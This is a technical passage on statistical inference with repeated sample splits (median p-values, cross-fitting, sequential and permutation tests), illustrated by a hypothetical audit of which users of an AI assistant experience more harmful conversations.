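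The second part proves less than it may seem to, because its condition assumes most of what the auditor wants to know. The condition is that, under the null hypothesis, the median statistic is no more likely to be extreme than a single one. This is nearly the same as saying that the median p-value falls below α no more than a share α of the time. Chernozhukov and colleagues call the condition intuitive but acknowledge that it is hard to give general conditions on the data and the learner from which it would follow. Their support for it is numerical. It held in various experiments modelled on real applications, and they could not find a counterexample. Because the undoubled median usually gave fewer false positives than the nominal rate in those experiments, they recommend against doubling. In the earlier version of the paper, they were more cautious and adjusted the significance level to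 guarantee validity.

A simple model shows why doubling is unattractive. Guo and Shah (2023), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, suppose that the test statistics from different splits are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and that any two have correlation ρ. Take ρ = 0.5, a very large number of splits, and an effect that a single split would detect half the time at the 5% level. The following rates then follow from the normal distribution:

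| Rule | False positives | Real effect detected |
|---|---|---|
| One split | 5% | 50% |
| Median p-value | 1% | 50% |
| Twice the median p-value | 0.3% | 33% |

Here doubling the median p-value makes an already too cautious test even more cautious, and the auditor would do better with a single split. Guo and Shah, citing DiCiccio and colleagues, report that the same can happen with other worst-case rules for combining p-values.

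The median concentration condition is true in this model, but real statistics need not be jointly normal. Guo and Shah also prove that combining splits can make a test less safe. If a test compares the average of many standard normal statistics with a standard normal distribution, its false-positive rate can be as high as 2α, even though the average has a variance of at most 1. This can happen even if the statistics are interchangeable, as those from random splits are. Their result is about averages in a specially constructed case, so it isn't a counterexample to the median condition, but it does show that the condition needs to be justified.

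The kind of median also matters. Suppose there are two p-values, U and 1 − U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1, so each is valid alone. The *lower median* of two numbers is the smaller one, and it falls below α with probability 2α, the worst that the bound allows. The *central median* is their average, which here is always 0.5 and never significant. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the central median for this reason, while Meinshausen and colleagues used the lower one. The central median doesn't solve the problem in general. With 250 p-values that may depend on one another in any way, 126 of them could be at or below 0.05 in 9.9% of data sets, and then the central median would be too.

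The numerical evidence favors the undoubled median, which is probably good enough for exploratory work. But a developer who disputes an audit can fairly object that a median of 0.04 is significant only under an assumption that nobody has derived from more basic ones. The doubled value, 0.08, doesn't depend on that assumption. An auditor who expects a dispute should decide before the analysis which of the two will count, and publish both.

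### What exactly does a small median p-value reject?

The theorem's null hypothesis is that the feature equals its null value in every split. For the concentration gap, this means the ranking learned from the discovery sample has a true gap of zero, whichever 4,000 users are in that sample. The homogeneity null implies this hypothesis, because no ranking can separate users who all run the same risk. Rejecting the theorem's null therefore also rejects homogeneity.

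The alternative is that the gap is positive in at least some splits, but the median is unlikely to detect a gap that exists in only a minority of them. Suppose that in 40% of splits the learner finds the second-language phone users and the test gives a p-value of about 0.001. In the other 60% it ranks users by irrelevant attributes, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The median is then about 0.17, because the 40% with small p-values and the lowest sixth of the rest together make up half of all splits. The harm is real and 100 of 250 splits show it clearly, but the result is not significant. If the learner had found these users in 60% of splits, the median would have been about 0.001.

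By Rüger's result, an auditor with an unstable learner can instead use ten times the 10th percentile of the p-values, which is also valid and is at most about 0.01 here. The auditor must choose the percentile in advance. Gasparin and colleagues describe a rule by Hommel that allows the choice to depend on the p-values but multiplies the result by a further factor, about 6.1 for 250 splits. Here it gives about 0.015. Hommel's rule compares much less favorably with the median when the splits agree, because the median then needs a factor of 2 at most.

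### Median confidence intervals

If harm does vary between users, each discovery sample produces its own ranking, so the true gap differs from split to split. A confidence interval then needs a single target, and Chernozhukov and colleagues choose the median of the true gaps over all the splits. Covering this median requires a third condition, namely that the true gaps lie close to their median compared with the standard error of the estimate. A later section discusses whether the median is useful to an auditor.

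In the example, the standard error is 1.5 points. If every ranking had a true gap between 2.4 and 2.8 points, the differences would hardly matter. If 60% of the rankings had a true gap of 4 points and the rest had none, two splits in five would be off target by more than two standard errors, and the condition would fail. The condition needs a discovery sample large enough for the learner to find much the same ranking each time, and a test sample that is small by comparison. More data do not automatically help, because with 600,000 users the standard error would be 0.15 points, and even the differences between 2.4 and 2.8 points would matter unless the larger discovery samples also made the rankings more alike.

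With approximate normality and this third condition, the median of many 1 − α intervals covers the target with probability at least about 1 − 2α. A slightly stronger form of median concentration raises this to at least about 1 − α. The interval of 0.2 to 5.2 points in the table comes from 90% intervals, so its guaranteed coverage is about 80% under the weaker assumptions and about 90% under the stronger. An auditor who wants 90% under the weaker assumptions can take the medians of 95% intervals instead. The resulting interval, −0.3 to 5.7, includes zero, which is consistent with the doubled p-value of 0.08. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend the unadjusted version for intervals too, because its coverage exceeded the nominal level in their numerical work.

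They also offer an interval that doesn't require the true gaps to be similar across splits. It runs from the 25th percentile of the lower ends to the 75th percentile of the upper ends. If the auditor starts from 95% intervals, the resulting interval contains the true gap of a randomly chosen split with probability at least about 45%. This guarantee is weak, but unlike the median interval, this interval describes the range of gaps that different splits lead to. Following a suggestion by the economist Guido Imbens, they advise researchers to report how much the estimates vary across splits in any case.

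As a further argument for medians, Chernozhukov and colleagues give a *risk-contraction lemma*. It states that for any fixed target, the median estimate is on average at least as close as the estimate from a single split:

E|median estimate − target| ≤ E|single-split estimate − target|.

They say the same about the ends of the interval, and add that the median interval is never wider than the widest interval from any one split.

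The inequality is reasonable when estimates scatter evenly around their median, but it doesn't always hold. Suppose that, whatever the data, one split in three gives a gap of 3 points and the other two give 0, and that the target is 3. The median estimate is always 0, so it is off by 3 points, while a randomly chosen split is off by 2 on average. For an odd number of splits, the weaker result that the median estimate's error is no larger than the median of the splits' errors is always true. This is because if more than half of the estimates lie within some distance of the target, the median must too.

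The stronger claim does hold for averages. Ritzwoller and Romano prove that averaging over splits never increases the expected value of any convex measure of error, such as the absolute or squared error. Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer medians because a few splits with extreme results can't move them far. Ritzwoller and Romano reply that if the choice between the two matters, the researcher should find out why some splits give such extreme results. In an audit of rare harms, the reason might be that the bottom fifth in some splits happens to contain almost no harmful conversations.

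### Using the order of the splits

Gasparin and colleagues looked for a rule that keeps the guarantee of the doubled median but is less conservative. P-values from random splits are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Gasparin and colleagues prove that exchangeability can't improve any rule that ignores the order of the p-values, so the doubled median still needs its factor of 2. A better rule must use the order in which the auditor drew the splits.

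Their version of the median rule takes the lower median of the first p-value, then of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. The combined p-value is twice the smallest of these running medians. In the table, the running medians are 0.07, 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the combined p-value is 0.04 instead of 0.08. The rule is valid because Markov's inequality has a stronger form for exchangeable quantities. The ordinary form limits the chance that at least half of all the p-values are at or below α/2. The stronger form puts the same limit on the chance that, at one or more stages, at least half of the p-values so far are at or below α/2. The auditor can therefore add splits one at a time and stop whenever the result seems stable. In one of their examples, with three p-values, the chance of detecting a real effect rose from 51% to 62%.

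For an audit, though, the rule has a serious drawback, because its result depends on the order of the splits. If the same five splits had come in the order 0.004, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.21, the combined p-value would have been 0.008. In the opposite order it would have been 0.08. More splits don't remove this dependence, because later splits can't cancel a low running median near the start. Two auditors with the same data could still disagree after thousands of splits, and one who wanted a finding could reshuffle until a small p-value came first. Gasparin and colleagues warn of the same abuse for rules that use an extra random number. The order-based rule is sound if the auditor publishes the random seed before the analysis, but an auditor who can credibly commit to a seed could also commit to a single split.

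### Estimating how the splits are related

The doubled median is conservative because it must be valid under every possible dependence between splits. Guo and Shah's method, *rank-transformed subsampling*, instead estimates the dependence from the data. In the simple model above, if the correlation were known, a test based on the average statistic could detect the effect 75% of the time, with a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. The method is designed to achieve this performance without assuming normality.

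The auditor first averages the test statistics from, say, 200 splits of all 6,000 users. To learn how such an average varies by chance, the auditor repeats the whole analysis on much smaller subsamples. Guo and Shah use n/log n users in each, which is 689 here. Each shuffle of the 6,000 users can be cut into eight subsamples that don't overlap, so 100 shuffles give 800. Each subsample is also split 200 times, which gives a table of test statistics with 800 rows and 200 columns.

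If harm really varies, the subsamples will show that too, so their statistics will be too high on average and the finding from the full data will look less remarkable than it should. The rank transform removes this bias. The auditor ranks all 160,000 statistics together and replaces each with the value that a standard normal distribution would have at that rank. The statistics as a whole now look as they would if the null were true, but those in the same row remain related as before. The auditor then averages each row again and takes the 95th percentile of the 800 averages as the cut-off for the average from the full data.

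Guo and Shah prove that the false-positive rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. Their proof assumes that the statistic from one split has a known distribution under the null, and that the average over splits converges to a continuous distribution, which need not be known. Gasparin and colleagues expect the method to be more powerful than their own when its assumptions hold, but point out that it offers only large-sample guarantees and takes far more computation. In this example, it would require training 160,000 extra learners.

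Rare harms make the large-sample guarantee doubtful. A subsample of 689 users contains about 34 harmful conversations. If a third of these users form the test set, each fifth of the ranking has 46 users and two or three harmful conversations, too few for a normal approximation. The method looks better suited to an audit with hundreds of thousands of users, or to a common harm, than to the audit in the example.

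### How many splits are enough?

Using more splits reduces only the uncertainty that comes from dividing the users at random, since it does not add users. An auditor therefore needs enough splits that another auditor with the same data would get nearly the same answer. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that 250 were more than enough in the Indian trial, as further splits did not noticeably change their estimates or intervals.

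A number of splits that is enough for one data set may be too few for another. Ritzwoller and Romano examined a test for varying treatment effects, based on a method similar to the calibration slope, in an experiment on agricultural lending in Mali. They averaged the slope over 250 splits, then repeated this with new splits. The averages still ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 1.08 at the 95th, a spread equal to 28% of the typical standard error. The original analysis used 1,000 splits.

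Ritzwoller and Romano propose that researchers choose a tolerance instead of a number. The researcher decides how large a difference between two runs would matter, ξ, and how often a larger one is acceptable, β. The computer keeps drawing splits until the estimated variance of the running average is at most

½ (ξ / z)²,

where z is the 1 − β/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution, or 1.96 for β = 5%. If ξ is small enough, two independent runs will then differ by more than ξ about 5% of the time, whatever the data or the learner. Suppose the estimated concentration gap has a standard deviation of 1.3 points across splits. A tolerance of 0.2 points takes about 325 splits, and a tolerance of 0.1 points takes four times as many.

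This guarantee applies to averages, but an auditor can also check how stable the verdict from a median p-value is. The median is below 0.05 when more than half of the splits are significant. If 55% of all possible splits are significant, a run of 100 splits will still put the median above 0.05 about one time in six. With 250 splits this happens about one time in 18, and with 1,000 about one time in 1,300. If only 51% of all possible splits are significant, a run of 250 will put the median above 0.05 almost 40% of the time. Reporting the share of significant splits next to the median p-value therefore helps readers see whether the verdict was close.

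An auditor can still redraw all the splits repeatedly and publish the most convenient result. Ritzwoller and Romano acknowledge this, but note that such a search takes much more computation when each run requires hundreds of splits and results barely differ between runs.

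## Can every user serve both to find the subgroup and to test it?

Over 250 random splits, nearly all 6,000 users are in the test sample for some splits and in the discovery sample for the others. The median p-value gains little from this, because it is still the p-value of a typical test on 2,000 users. A test on all 6,000 would cut the standard error of the concentration gap from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.9.

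Kim and Ramdas (2020), in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*, worked out the effect of splitting on a related problem, testing whether the means of many variables are all zero. Splitting the data in half weakens the signal by a factor of √2 compared with the corresponding test on all the data, so an analyst would need about 41% more observations to compensate.

### Cross-fitting

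*Cross-fitting* is the usual way to avoid this loss. The auditor divides the 6,000 users at random into five folds of 1,200, trains the learner on four of them, and tests its scores on the fifth. The auditor repeats this until each fold has been the test sample once. This tests every user with a score from a learner trained without that user's harm label.

This gives five test statistics, each an estimated concentration gap divided by its standard error. If there is no real difference, each one is roughly standard normal. If they were also independent, their sum divided by √5 would be roughly standard normal too, and the auditor could compute a p-value from it. Wager (2024) calls this the naive approach in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity* and shows that it gives too many false positives.

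That may surprise economists, who routinely use cross-fitting to estimate average treatment effects. In that setting, the analyst chooses what to estimate in advance, and the learner only helps remove noise and bias from the estimate. In an audit, the learner determines which users the analyst compares. Wager notes that the standard argument for cross-fitting does not cover this case.

### One coincidence counted twice

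Our own derivation, for two folds and a very simple learner, shows what goes wrong. We code each of the 40 attributes as +1 for users who have it and −1 for those who don't. Let e be a user's harm label minus the overall harm rate, which we treat as known. Under the homogeneity null, e has mean zero and variance σ² = 0.0475, whatever the user's attributes.

The learner gives attribute j a weight aⱼ, the average of e × xⱼ over the m = 3,000 users in fold A. This weight is half the difference in harm rate between users with the attribute and users without it. A user's harm score is the sum of aⱼxⱼ over all 40 attributes. Training on fold B instead gives weights bⱼ.

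To test A's scores on fold B, the auditor calculates the covariance between score and harm label there:

average over B of e × (a₁x₁ + … + a₄₀x₄₀) = a₁b₁ + … + a₄₀b₄₀.

Testing B's scores on fold A gives b₁a₁ + … + b₄₀a₄₀, which is the same number. The two tests differ only in their standard errors, σ|a|/√m and σ|b|/√m, where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists of weights. Under the null, each list is 40 entries of noise, so their lengths are nearly equal and the two test statistics have a correlation of about 0.99.

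The naive approach adds these two statistics and divides by √2. If the statistics were independent, the result would have a variance of 1. Here it is √2 times a single statistic, with a variance of nearly 2. A nominal 5% two-sided test therefore rejects about 17% of the time, and a one-sided test about 12%.

Suppose that second-language writers happen to suffer more harm in both halves of the data. Fold A then seems to confirm what the learner found in fold B, and vice versa. The naive test counts this single coincidence as two pieces of evidence.

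Using more folds doesn't help. Each statistic compares one fold with all the others, so every pair of folds still enters the sum twice, and with many attributes the variance stays near 2. Having few attributes helps somewhat, but even with two folds and a single attribute, the two-sided false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

Kim and Ramdas prove a general version of the two-fold result for tests of a mean. Each of the two statistics has a standard normal distribution in large samples, but their sum isn't normal, so the auditor can't repair the test just by estimating the correlation between them. Guo and Shah simulated the same kind of statistic with three variables, averaged it over 200 splits, and again found a clearly non-normal distribution. Their rank-transformed subsampling, described in the last section, is one way to estimate such a distribution from the data.

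The problem is worst when there is no subgroup to find, which is the case the false-positive rate describes. If harm depends strongly on an attribute, the learners in all folds pick it up, and their scores depend much less on the noise in their training data.

### Testing the folds in order

Wager proposes a different order of work, adapted from a method that Luedtke and van der Laan published in 2016. With five folds, the auditor would:

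1. Train on fold 1 and test on fold 2.
2. Train on folds 1 and 2 and test on fold 3.
3. Train on folds 1 to 3 and test on fold 4.
4. Train on folds 1 to 4 and test on fold 5.
5. Add the four test statistics, divide by √4, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

When the auditor reaches fold 4, for example, the scores and earlier test results depend only on folds 1 to 3, and the users in fold 4 are a fresh random draw. If the null is true, the new statistic is therefore standard normal whatever the earlier results were. This makes it independent of the earlier statistics, so the auditor can validly add the four statistics. (With real data, the distribution is only approximately normal, so Wager relies on a theorem about *martingales*, running totals whose expected next change is always zero.) In the linear example, each pair of folds now enters the sum once.

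Ordinary cross-fitting has no such order, because the learner tested on fold 2 has trained on fold 3 and vice versa.

To compare the methods, Wager simulated randomized trials with 1,000 people and ten attributes. A causal forest predicted each person's treatment effect, and the test compared the average effect in the top half of the ranking with that in the bottom half. The treatment had no effect in one setting, while in the other its effect grew with one of the attributes. He used five folds, a 5% significance level and 10,000 repetitions.

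| | Naive | Median of the five p-values | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 9.68% | 0.16% | 5.21% |
| Real variation detected | 83.40% | 21.14% | 65.52% |

The median detected only about a fifth of the real effects here, and its false-positive rate was close to the 0.12% that five independent p-values would give. If four folds each give a statistic of 1.2, each one-sided p-value is 0.12, and so is their median. The sequential test adds the four statistics and divides by 2 to get 2.4, which has a p-value of 0.008, because four moderate results in the same direction are unlikely to occur by chance.

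The sequential test never tests the users in fold 1, and its first learner trains on only 1,200 users, about 60 of whom had harmful conversations. Its result again depends partly on chance, because it varies with how the auditor divided and ordered the folds.

### What happens with repeated splits

In *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher–Schultz Lecture"*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) welcomed the sequential test but pointed out that a median over five folds is not the procedure they recommend. Each fold in Wager's comparison contains only a fifth of the data, while their own test samples contain a third. Using his code, they reran the simulation with their own method and also repeated the sequential and naive tests over 100 random divisions of the data. In these runs, the sequential and naive tests used three folds.

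| | False positives, one division | Detected, one division | False positives, 100 divisions | Detected, 100 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts (⅔ training, ⅓ test) | 5.11% | 44.73% | 0.00% | 41.11% |
| Sequential | 4.65% | 62.71% | 0.03% | 64.68% |
| Naive | 8.40% | 81.01% | 0.81% | 84.25% |

Their actual method is about twice as powerful as it looked from the median over five folds, but the sequential test is still much more powerful. Combining the two ideas by repeating the sequential test made it slightly more powerful and nearly eliminated false positives. Each sequential p-value is valid on its own, so twice their median is also valid, by the argument in the last section.

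Surprisingly, the naive test in the last row, which is invalid on a single division, became the most powerful of all when repeated, with a false-positive rate far below 5%. The authors call it "a very strong winner" for this particular null. They don't expect it to do as well in more general problems, where the true pattern isn't flat, sparse or otherwise quick for a learner to pick up.

Auditors have even more reason for caution, because the result may not hold for the homogeneity null either. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that the naive test is valid in large samples if the learner can recover a flat pattern when the true pattern is flat. The linear learner above can do this, since its weights shrink towards zero as the number of users grows. But the test depends on the relative sizes of the weights, which remain pure noise, so the test's false-positive rate stays at 17%.

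Repeating the test over many divisions only partly solves this problem for the linear learner. With three folds and many attributes, the pooled statistic has a variance of 2. By our calculation, the random sample of users contributes 4/3 and the random division into folds contributes 2/3. Taking a median over many divisions removes only the second part. The remaining variance still gives about 9% false positives in a two-sided 5% test. With five folds, the false positive rate is 12%. (With two folds, the remaining variance happens to be 1, as the test assumes.) The forests in the simulation did much better, presumably because their predictions under the null change more from one division to the next. Auditors shouldn't rely on the repeated naive test unless they have checked how their particular learner behaves.

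### A single round with a corrected variance

Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized experiments"*, object to the amount of computation that repeated splitting takes. They do a single round of cross-fitting, average the estimates from the L folds, and correct the variance for the dependence between folds:

variance of the average = variance of one fold's estimate − (L − 1)/L × E(V²),

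where V² is the sample variance of the L estimates.

In the audit, one fold of 1,200 users gives a concentration gap with a standard error of about 2 points, or a variance of 4. If the five folds were independent, their estimates would also have a sample variance of about 4, and the formula would give 4 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.8, a standard error of 0.9 points. If the estimates were correlated and their expected sample variance were only 2, the formula would give 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, a standard error of 1.5 points. When the folds agree more closely than independent samples would, the method attributes the extra agreement to shared noise. In the two-fold linear example, the two covariances are identical, so V² is zero and the correction correctly leaves the variance of a single fold.

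But five numbers give a poor estimate of a variance. Imai and Li, who develop the theory in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, report there that plugging in the observed V² often produced a negative total. They therefore cap V² at the variance of one fold's estimate, which makes the method somewhat conservative. In the example, the standard error can't fall below 0.9.

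Their intervals are for the group average that the learner would achieve, averaged over all possible training samples of the same size. This target depends on the learning algorithm and the sample size, and no single ranking need match it. The theory requires the learner's results to stabilize quickly as the training sample grows. A learner that finds the second-language phone users in 60% of splits and nothing in the rest might not meet this requirement.

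Imai and Li compared their intervals with the repeated-split ones on simulated trials of 100, 500 and 2,500 people, using the attributes from a public competition dataset. The nominal 95% intervals from 250 splits covered the true value nearly 100% of the time in every case, and took about 40 times as much computation as Imai and Li's. The published comparison averages over splits, but medians gave nearly identical results. Imai and Li's intervals were also conservative, but less so, and were generally shorter. In large samples, the repeated-split method did about as well as theirs when it also used a second learner to predict outcomes without the treatment.

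Imai and Li suspect that the excess coverage comes from the use of Markov's inequality in the theory. There may be a simpler reason. If every split produces nearly the same ranking, the typical estimate over many splits is almost as precise as one from the full sample, but the median interval is still as wide as one from a third of the sample. That makes the interval about √3 times too wide, so it covers the truth about 99.9% of the time instead of 95%.

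### Choosing the best of five seeds

A single round is quick, but an auditor may again be tempted to redraw the division until the result is convenient. The auditor can do this by trying several *seeds*, the starting numbers from which a computer generates its random divisions. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated this *seed mining* in trials of 1,000 people where the treatment had no effect. They compared the single-round method, using three folds, with the median of 100 splits, first without seed mining and then taking the largest estimate from five seeds.

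| | Single round | Median of 100 splits | Single round, best of five seeds | Median of 100 splits, best of five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Absolute error (MAD) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| False positives | 0.40% | 0.00% | 1.66% | 0.01% |

Mining distorted the estimate more than the test result. It raised the single-round estimate by 0.14, about one standard deviation, when the true value was zero. Even so, the test gave a false positive in only 1.66% of trials, because it was already so conservative. Trying hundreds of seeds would do more harm.

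The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one round against 100. An auditor could also average Imai and Li's estimate over many rounds, which should make it harder to mine, though the variance formula would then need more work. The reply also gives no detection rates for this comparison, so the false-positive rate of 0.00% could come from a test that almost never rejects anything.

### A central limit theorem for the average

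Fava builds on the last two methods by averaging over many rounds of cross-fitting. The distribution of this average is hard to find because every user helps to train some models and test others. His main result is that the average is approximately normal in large samples, with the same variance as if a single model had been fixed in advance and tested on everyone.

For the concentration gap, this would give the standard error of 0.9 points that the auditor was hoping for. Fava also shows how quickly repeated splitting approaches the same precision. With a share π of the data in the test sample and M splits, the variance is larger than that of a full-sample test by a factor of

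(1/π + M − 1) / M.

An estimate from one split, with a third of the users in the test sample, has three times the variance of an estimate that tests on every user. Averaging the estimates from 100 splits reduces the excess variance to 2%. Cross-fitting eliminates it in a single round.

The theorem assumes that the users are a random sample and that no outcomes are too extreme. A yes/no harm label always meets the second condition. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the trained model converges to some limit as the sample grows, but it allows the limit to be wrong and the convergence to be slow. Earlier theorems required the model to approach the truth at a certain speed, or to change very little when one observation changed, and complex learners may do neither.

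Fava can assume so little because he estimates the average true performance of the models actually trained. Each round trains several models, and each model's true performance depends on its training data. In the audit, the target is the average true concentration gap of the rankings that the auditor trained. Poor rankings lower the target itself, so their errors don't count as errors of the estimate. Targeting the gap of the best possible ranking would require showing that the learner had come close to it.

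The theorem doesn't cover the case where an auditor needs it most, which is when the attributes don't predict harm. The model then converges to one that gives every user the same score, so its ranking of users never settles, and a normal interval may cover the truth less often than it should. Wager found the same failure in the naive test. The theorem therefore justifies using the normal interval to estimate the size of a real difference, but not to test whether there is any difference.

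Fava proposes a correction for comparisons between a trained model and a simple baseline. He first tests whether any of the trained models beats the baseline, using an estimate of how the results from all the splits are correlated. If this test rejects, he reports the normal interval. Otherwise, he stretches the interval until it includes zero. He also describes a more conservative version for sorted groups, which takes longer to compute.

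One of his two applications closely resembles a harm audit, because it has no treatment and its yes-or-no outcome is almost as rare as harm in the running example. It covers 319 households in Accra, Ghana, of which 22 (about 7%) were below the poverty line in 2022–23. A random forest predicted each household's risk of poverty from information collected 13 years earlier. Among the third of households with the highest predicted risk, 12.2% were poor, against 4.6% in the lowest third. Repeated cross-fitting gave a p-value of 0.023 for this difference. Twice the median p-value was 0.228, and the sequential test, also repeated and doubled, gave 0.150.

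The doubling doesn't explain the contrast, because halving those two p-values leaves 0.114 and 0.075. But the result deserves caution because it is based on 22 poor households. Each test fold contains about seven of them, divided among three risk groups, which makes a normal approximation hard to trust.

The other application is an experiment by Karlan and List, who sent fundraising letters to past donors of a US nonprofit and offered to match the gifts of a random subset. Fava asked whether the offer raised donations more for some of 6,419 recent donors than for others. He combined up to four learners, chosen at random from ten, into one score, and repeated the analysis with different learners and divisions. With four learners and all the donors, his method found significant variation at the 10% level in more than 75% of runs. The median method and the sequential test had p-values above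 10% in most runs. At the 5% level, the median method almost never found significant variation, and the sequential test did so in less than 20% of runs, even with ten folds.

To see whether the extra findings were real, Fava shuffled the record of who had received the offer, which removes any true variation. With two or three folds, his method then gave false positives less than 5% of the time. With five or ten folds and all 6,419 donors, the rate rose slightly above 5% but stayed below 10%. The rate rises more with the linear learner. By the calculation above, its average over many rounds has one-sided false-positive rates of about 5%, 8%, 10% and 11% with two, three, five and ten folds. Fava's recommendation of three folds and four learners is reasonable, but it rests on simulations and may not suit every learner.

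He also provides a limit on how much higher the p-value could be if another analyst used a new set of random divisions. The limit holds except with some small chance, such as 5%. As a safe guideline, he suggests that the number of rounds be at least a tenth of the sample size, or 600 in the audit.

### Shuffling the harm labels

An auditor who only wants to know whether harm varies with the attributes can avoid these approximations. The expected value of a yes/no label determines its whole distribution, so the homogeneity null means that labels and attributes are independent. If they are independent, the 300 harmful conversations were as likely to fall on any other 300 of the 6,000 users.

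The auditor can therefore generate data in which the null is true by shuffling the harm labels among the users and leaving the attributes in place. This is a *permutation test*:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real data, from the division into folds to the final pooled statistic.
2. Shuffle the 6,000 labels and run the whole analysis again. Do this 999 times.
3. Count how many shuffled data sets give a statistic at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

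If 12 of the shuffled data sets do at least as well, the p-value is 0.013. Under the null, the real data set is equivalent to one more shuffle, so its statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The test is therefore valid for any learner and any number of users, without a normal approximation. Kim and Ramdas say permutation can be used with any statistic, including an average over many splits, and recommend a closely related method for their own problem.

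This makes even the naive statistic safe to use. In the two-fold linear example, shuffling would show that the two-sided cut-off should be about 2.8 instead of 1.96. The auditor doesn't strictly need to split the data, because the shuffled analyses overfit as much as the real one. Without a split, every user can be used fully both to find the subgroup and to test it.

For each shuffle, the auditor must repeat every step that used the labels, including choosing between learners and tuning their settings. If the auditor tried four learners on the real labels and kept the best, they must do the same with each set of shuffled labels. One round of five-fold cross-fitting with 999 shuffles means training about 5,000 learners. Using 100 rounds per shuffle raises that to 500,000, three times as many as rank-transformed subsampling needed in the last section's example. That is feasible for a linear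 model or a small forest, but not for a learner that takes an hour to train.

The more serious limitation is that the test only addresses the homogeneity null. A small p-value shows that harm depends on the attributes in some way. The test doesn't give a confidence interval for the concentration gap, because the shuffled data show how the estimate varies when there is no gap, and it may vary differently when there is one. The auditor also can't use the same shuffles to test whether anything besides second-language writing matters. That would require shuffling labels separately among second-language writers and among everyone else, which keeps the difference between the two groups intact. If the label is a severity score from 0 to 10, two groups can also have the same average but different spreads. The labels then depend on the attributes even though the homogeneity null is true, and the test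 may reject for that reason.

Shuffling is less helpful for the causal question. The auditor can shuffle which users received the new version, but this tests whether the new version changed the outcome for anyone. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* describes a randomization test by Ding, Feller and Miratrix that allows for an effect and is also valid without large samples. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is the same for every individual within a group, which is rarely plausible with yes/no labels. If a new version raises the harm rate by 2 points, it turns a few harmless conversations into harmful ones and leaves the rest unchanged, so its effect differs between individuals even if every kind of user faces the same increase in risk.

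## Which users does a significant result describe?

A permutation test can show that harm depends on the attributes, and a median p-value can show that a learner finds users who suffer more of it, but neither result identifies those users. With 250 splits, the learner may have found 250 different groups, so there may be no single group that the result describes. Chernozhukov and colleagues write in the earlier version of their paper that different partitions of the data yield different targets.

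### Three splits, three groups

Suppose that harm in the running example is concentrated among 750 users who write in a second language, connect by phone and mostly use the assistant at night. Of these users, 12% have a harmful conversation, compared with 4% of everyone else. The two groups together have 300 harmful conversations.

The auditor's learner reports only the worst pair of attributes. Three pairs fit equally well. Second-language phone users have a harm rate of 8%, because half of them are night users at 12% and half are day users at 4%. The same goes for second-language night users and for phone users at night, and outside each of these groups the rate is 4%. Luck therefore decides which pair looks worst in a discovery sample of 4,000. Three splits might give these results in test samples of 2,000:

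| Split | Group found | Harm in the group | Harm outside it | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second-language phone users | 38 of 500 (7.6%) | 62 of 1,500 (4.1%) | 0.001 |
| 2 | Second-language night users | 40 of 500 (8.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 0.0002 |
| 3 | Phone users at night | 36 of 500 (7.2%) | 64 of 1,500 (4.3%) | 0.005 |

The median p-value is 0.001, which is significant even when doubled, but the auditor tested each group only once. Any two of the groups share half their members.

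If the auditor announces that second-language phone users suffer more harm, the claim is true on average but false for the half who use the assistant by day. A less stable learner can lead to a worse mistake. If it finds the right users in only 60% of splits, as in an earlier example, the median p-value is again about 0.001. But an auditor who takes the group from a randomly chosen split has a 40% chance of naming a group that suffers no extra harm.

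### What the rejection supports

Strictly, a small median p-value rejects only the hypothesis that the true gap is zero in every split. It is also roughly right to say that the learning procedure usually finds users with higher harm, if "usually" means about half the time or more. Suppose that some splits find a real difference and have p-values near zero, while the p-values from the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The median then falls below 0.05 once about 47% of splits have found a real difference.

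The estimated size of the gap also depends on whether a method targets the median or the average across rankings. If 60% of the rankings have a true gap of 4 points and the rest have none, the median gap that Chernozhukov and colleagues target is 4, the same as if every ranking had a 4-point gap, while the average that Fava targets is 2.4. The average is the expected gap for a ranking drawn at random, so it is more useful when rankings are unstable. When rankings are stable, the median and average are nearly equal.

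In the published paper, Chernozhukov and colleagues describe targets that depend on the split as one drawback of assuming so little about the learner. As the discovery sample grows, the slope settles on a fixed number only if the learner's scores also settle. Chernozhukov and colleagues advise researchers who think a particular characteristic is important to specify it in advance.

### Do the splits agree?

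To check how much the groups change between splits, an auditor can first look at the spread of the estimates. The estimates would vary even if every split picked the same group. With a third of the users in each test sample, their standard deviation across splits would then be √(2/3), or about 0.8, times the standard error from one split. If that standard error is 1.5 points, the standard deviation would be 1.2 points. In the case where 40% of the rankings have no true gap, it would be about 2.3 points. A spread well above 0.8 standard errors therefore suggests that some splits find users who are much worse off than those found by other splits.

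Even different groups can produce a spread close to the benchmark. The three pairs above all have a true gap of 4 points, so their estimates would vary as little as those for a single group. The auditor therefore also needs to compare who is in the groups. For any two splits, about 667 users are in neither discovery sample, and the auditor can count how many of those users in one split's top fifth are also in the other's.

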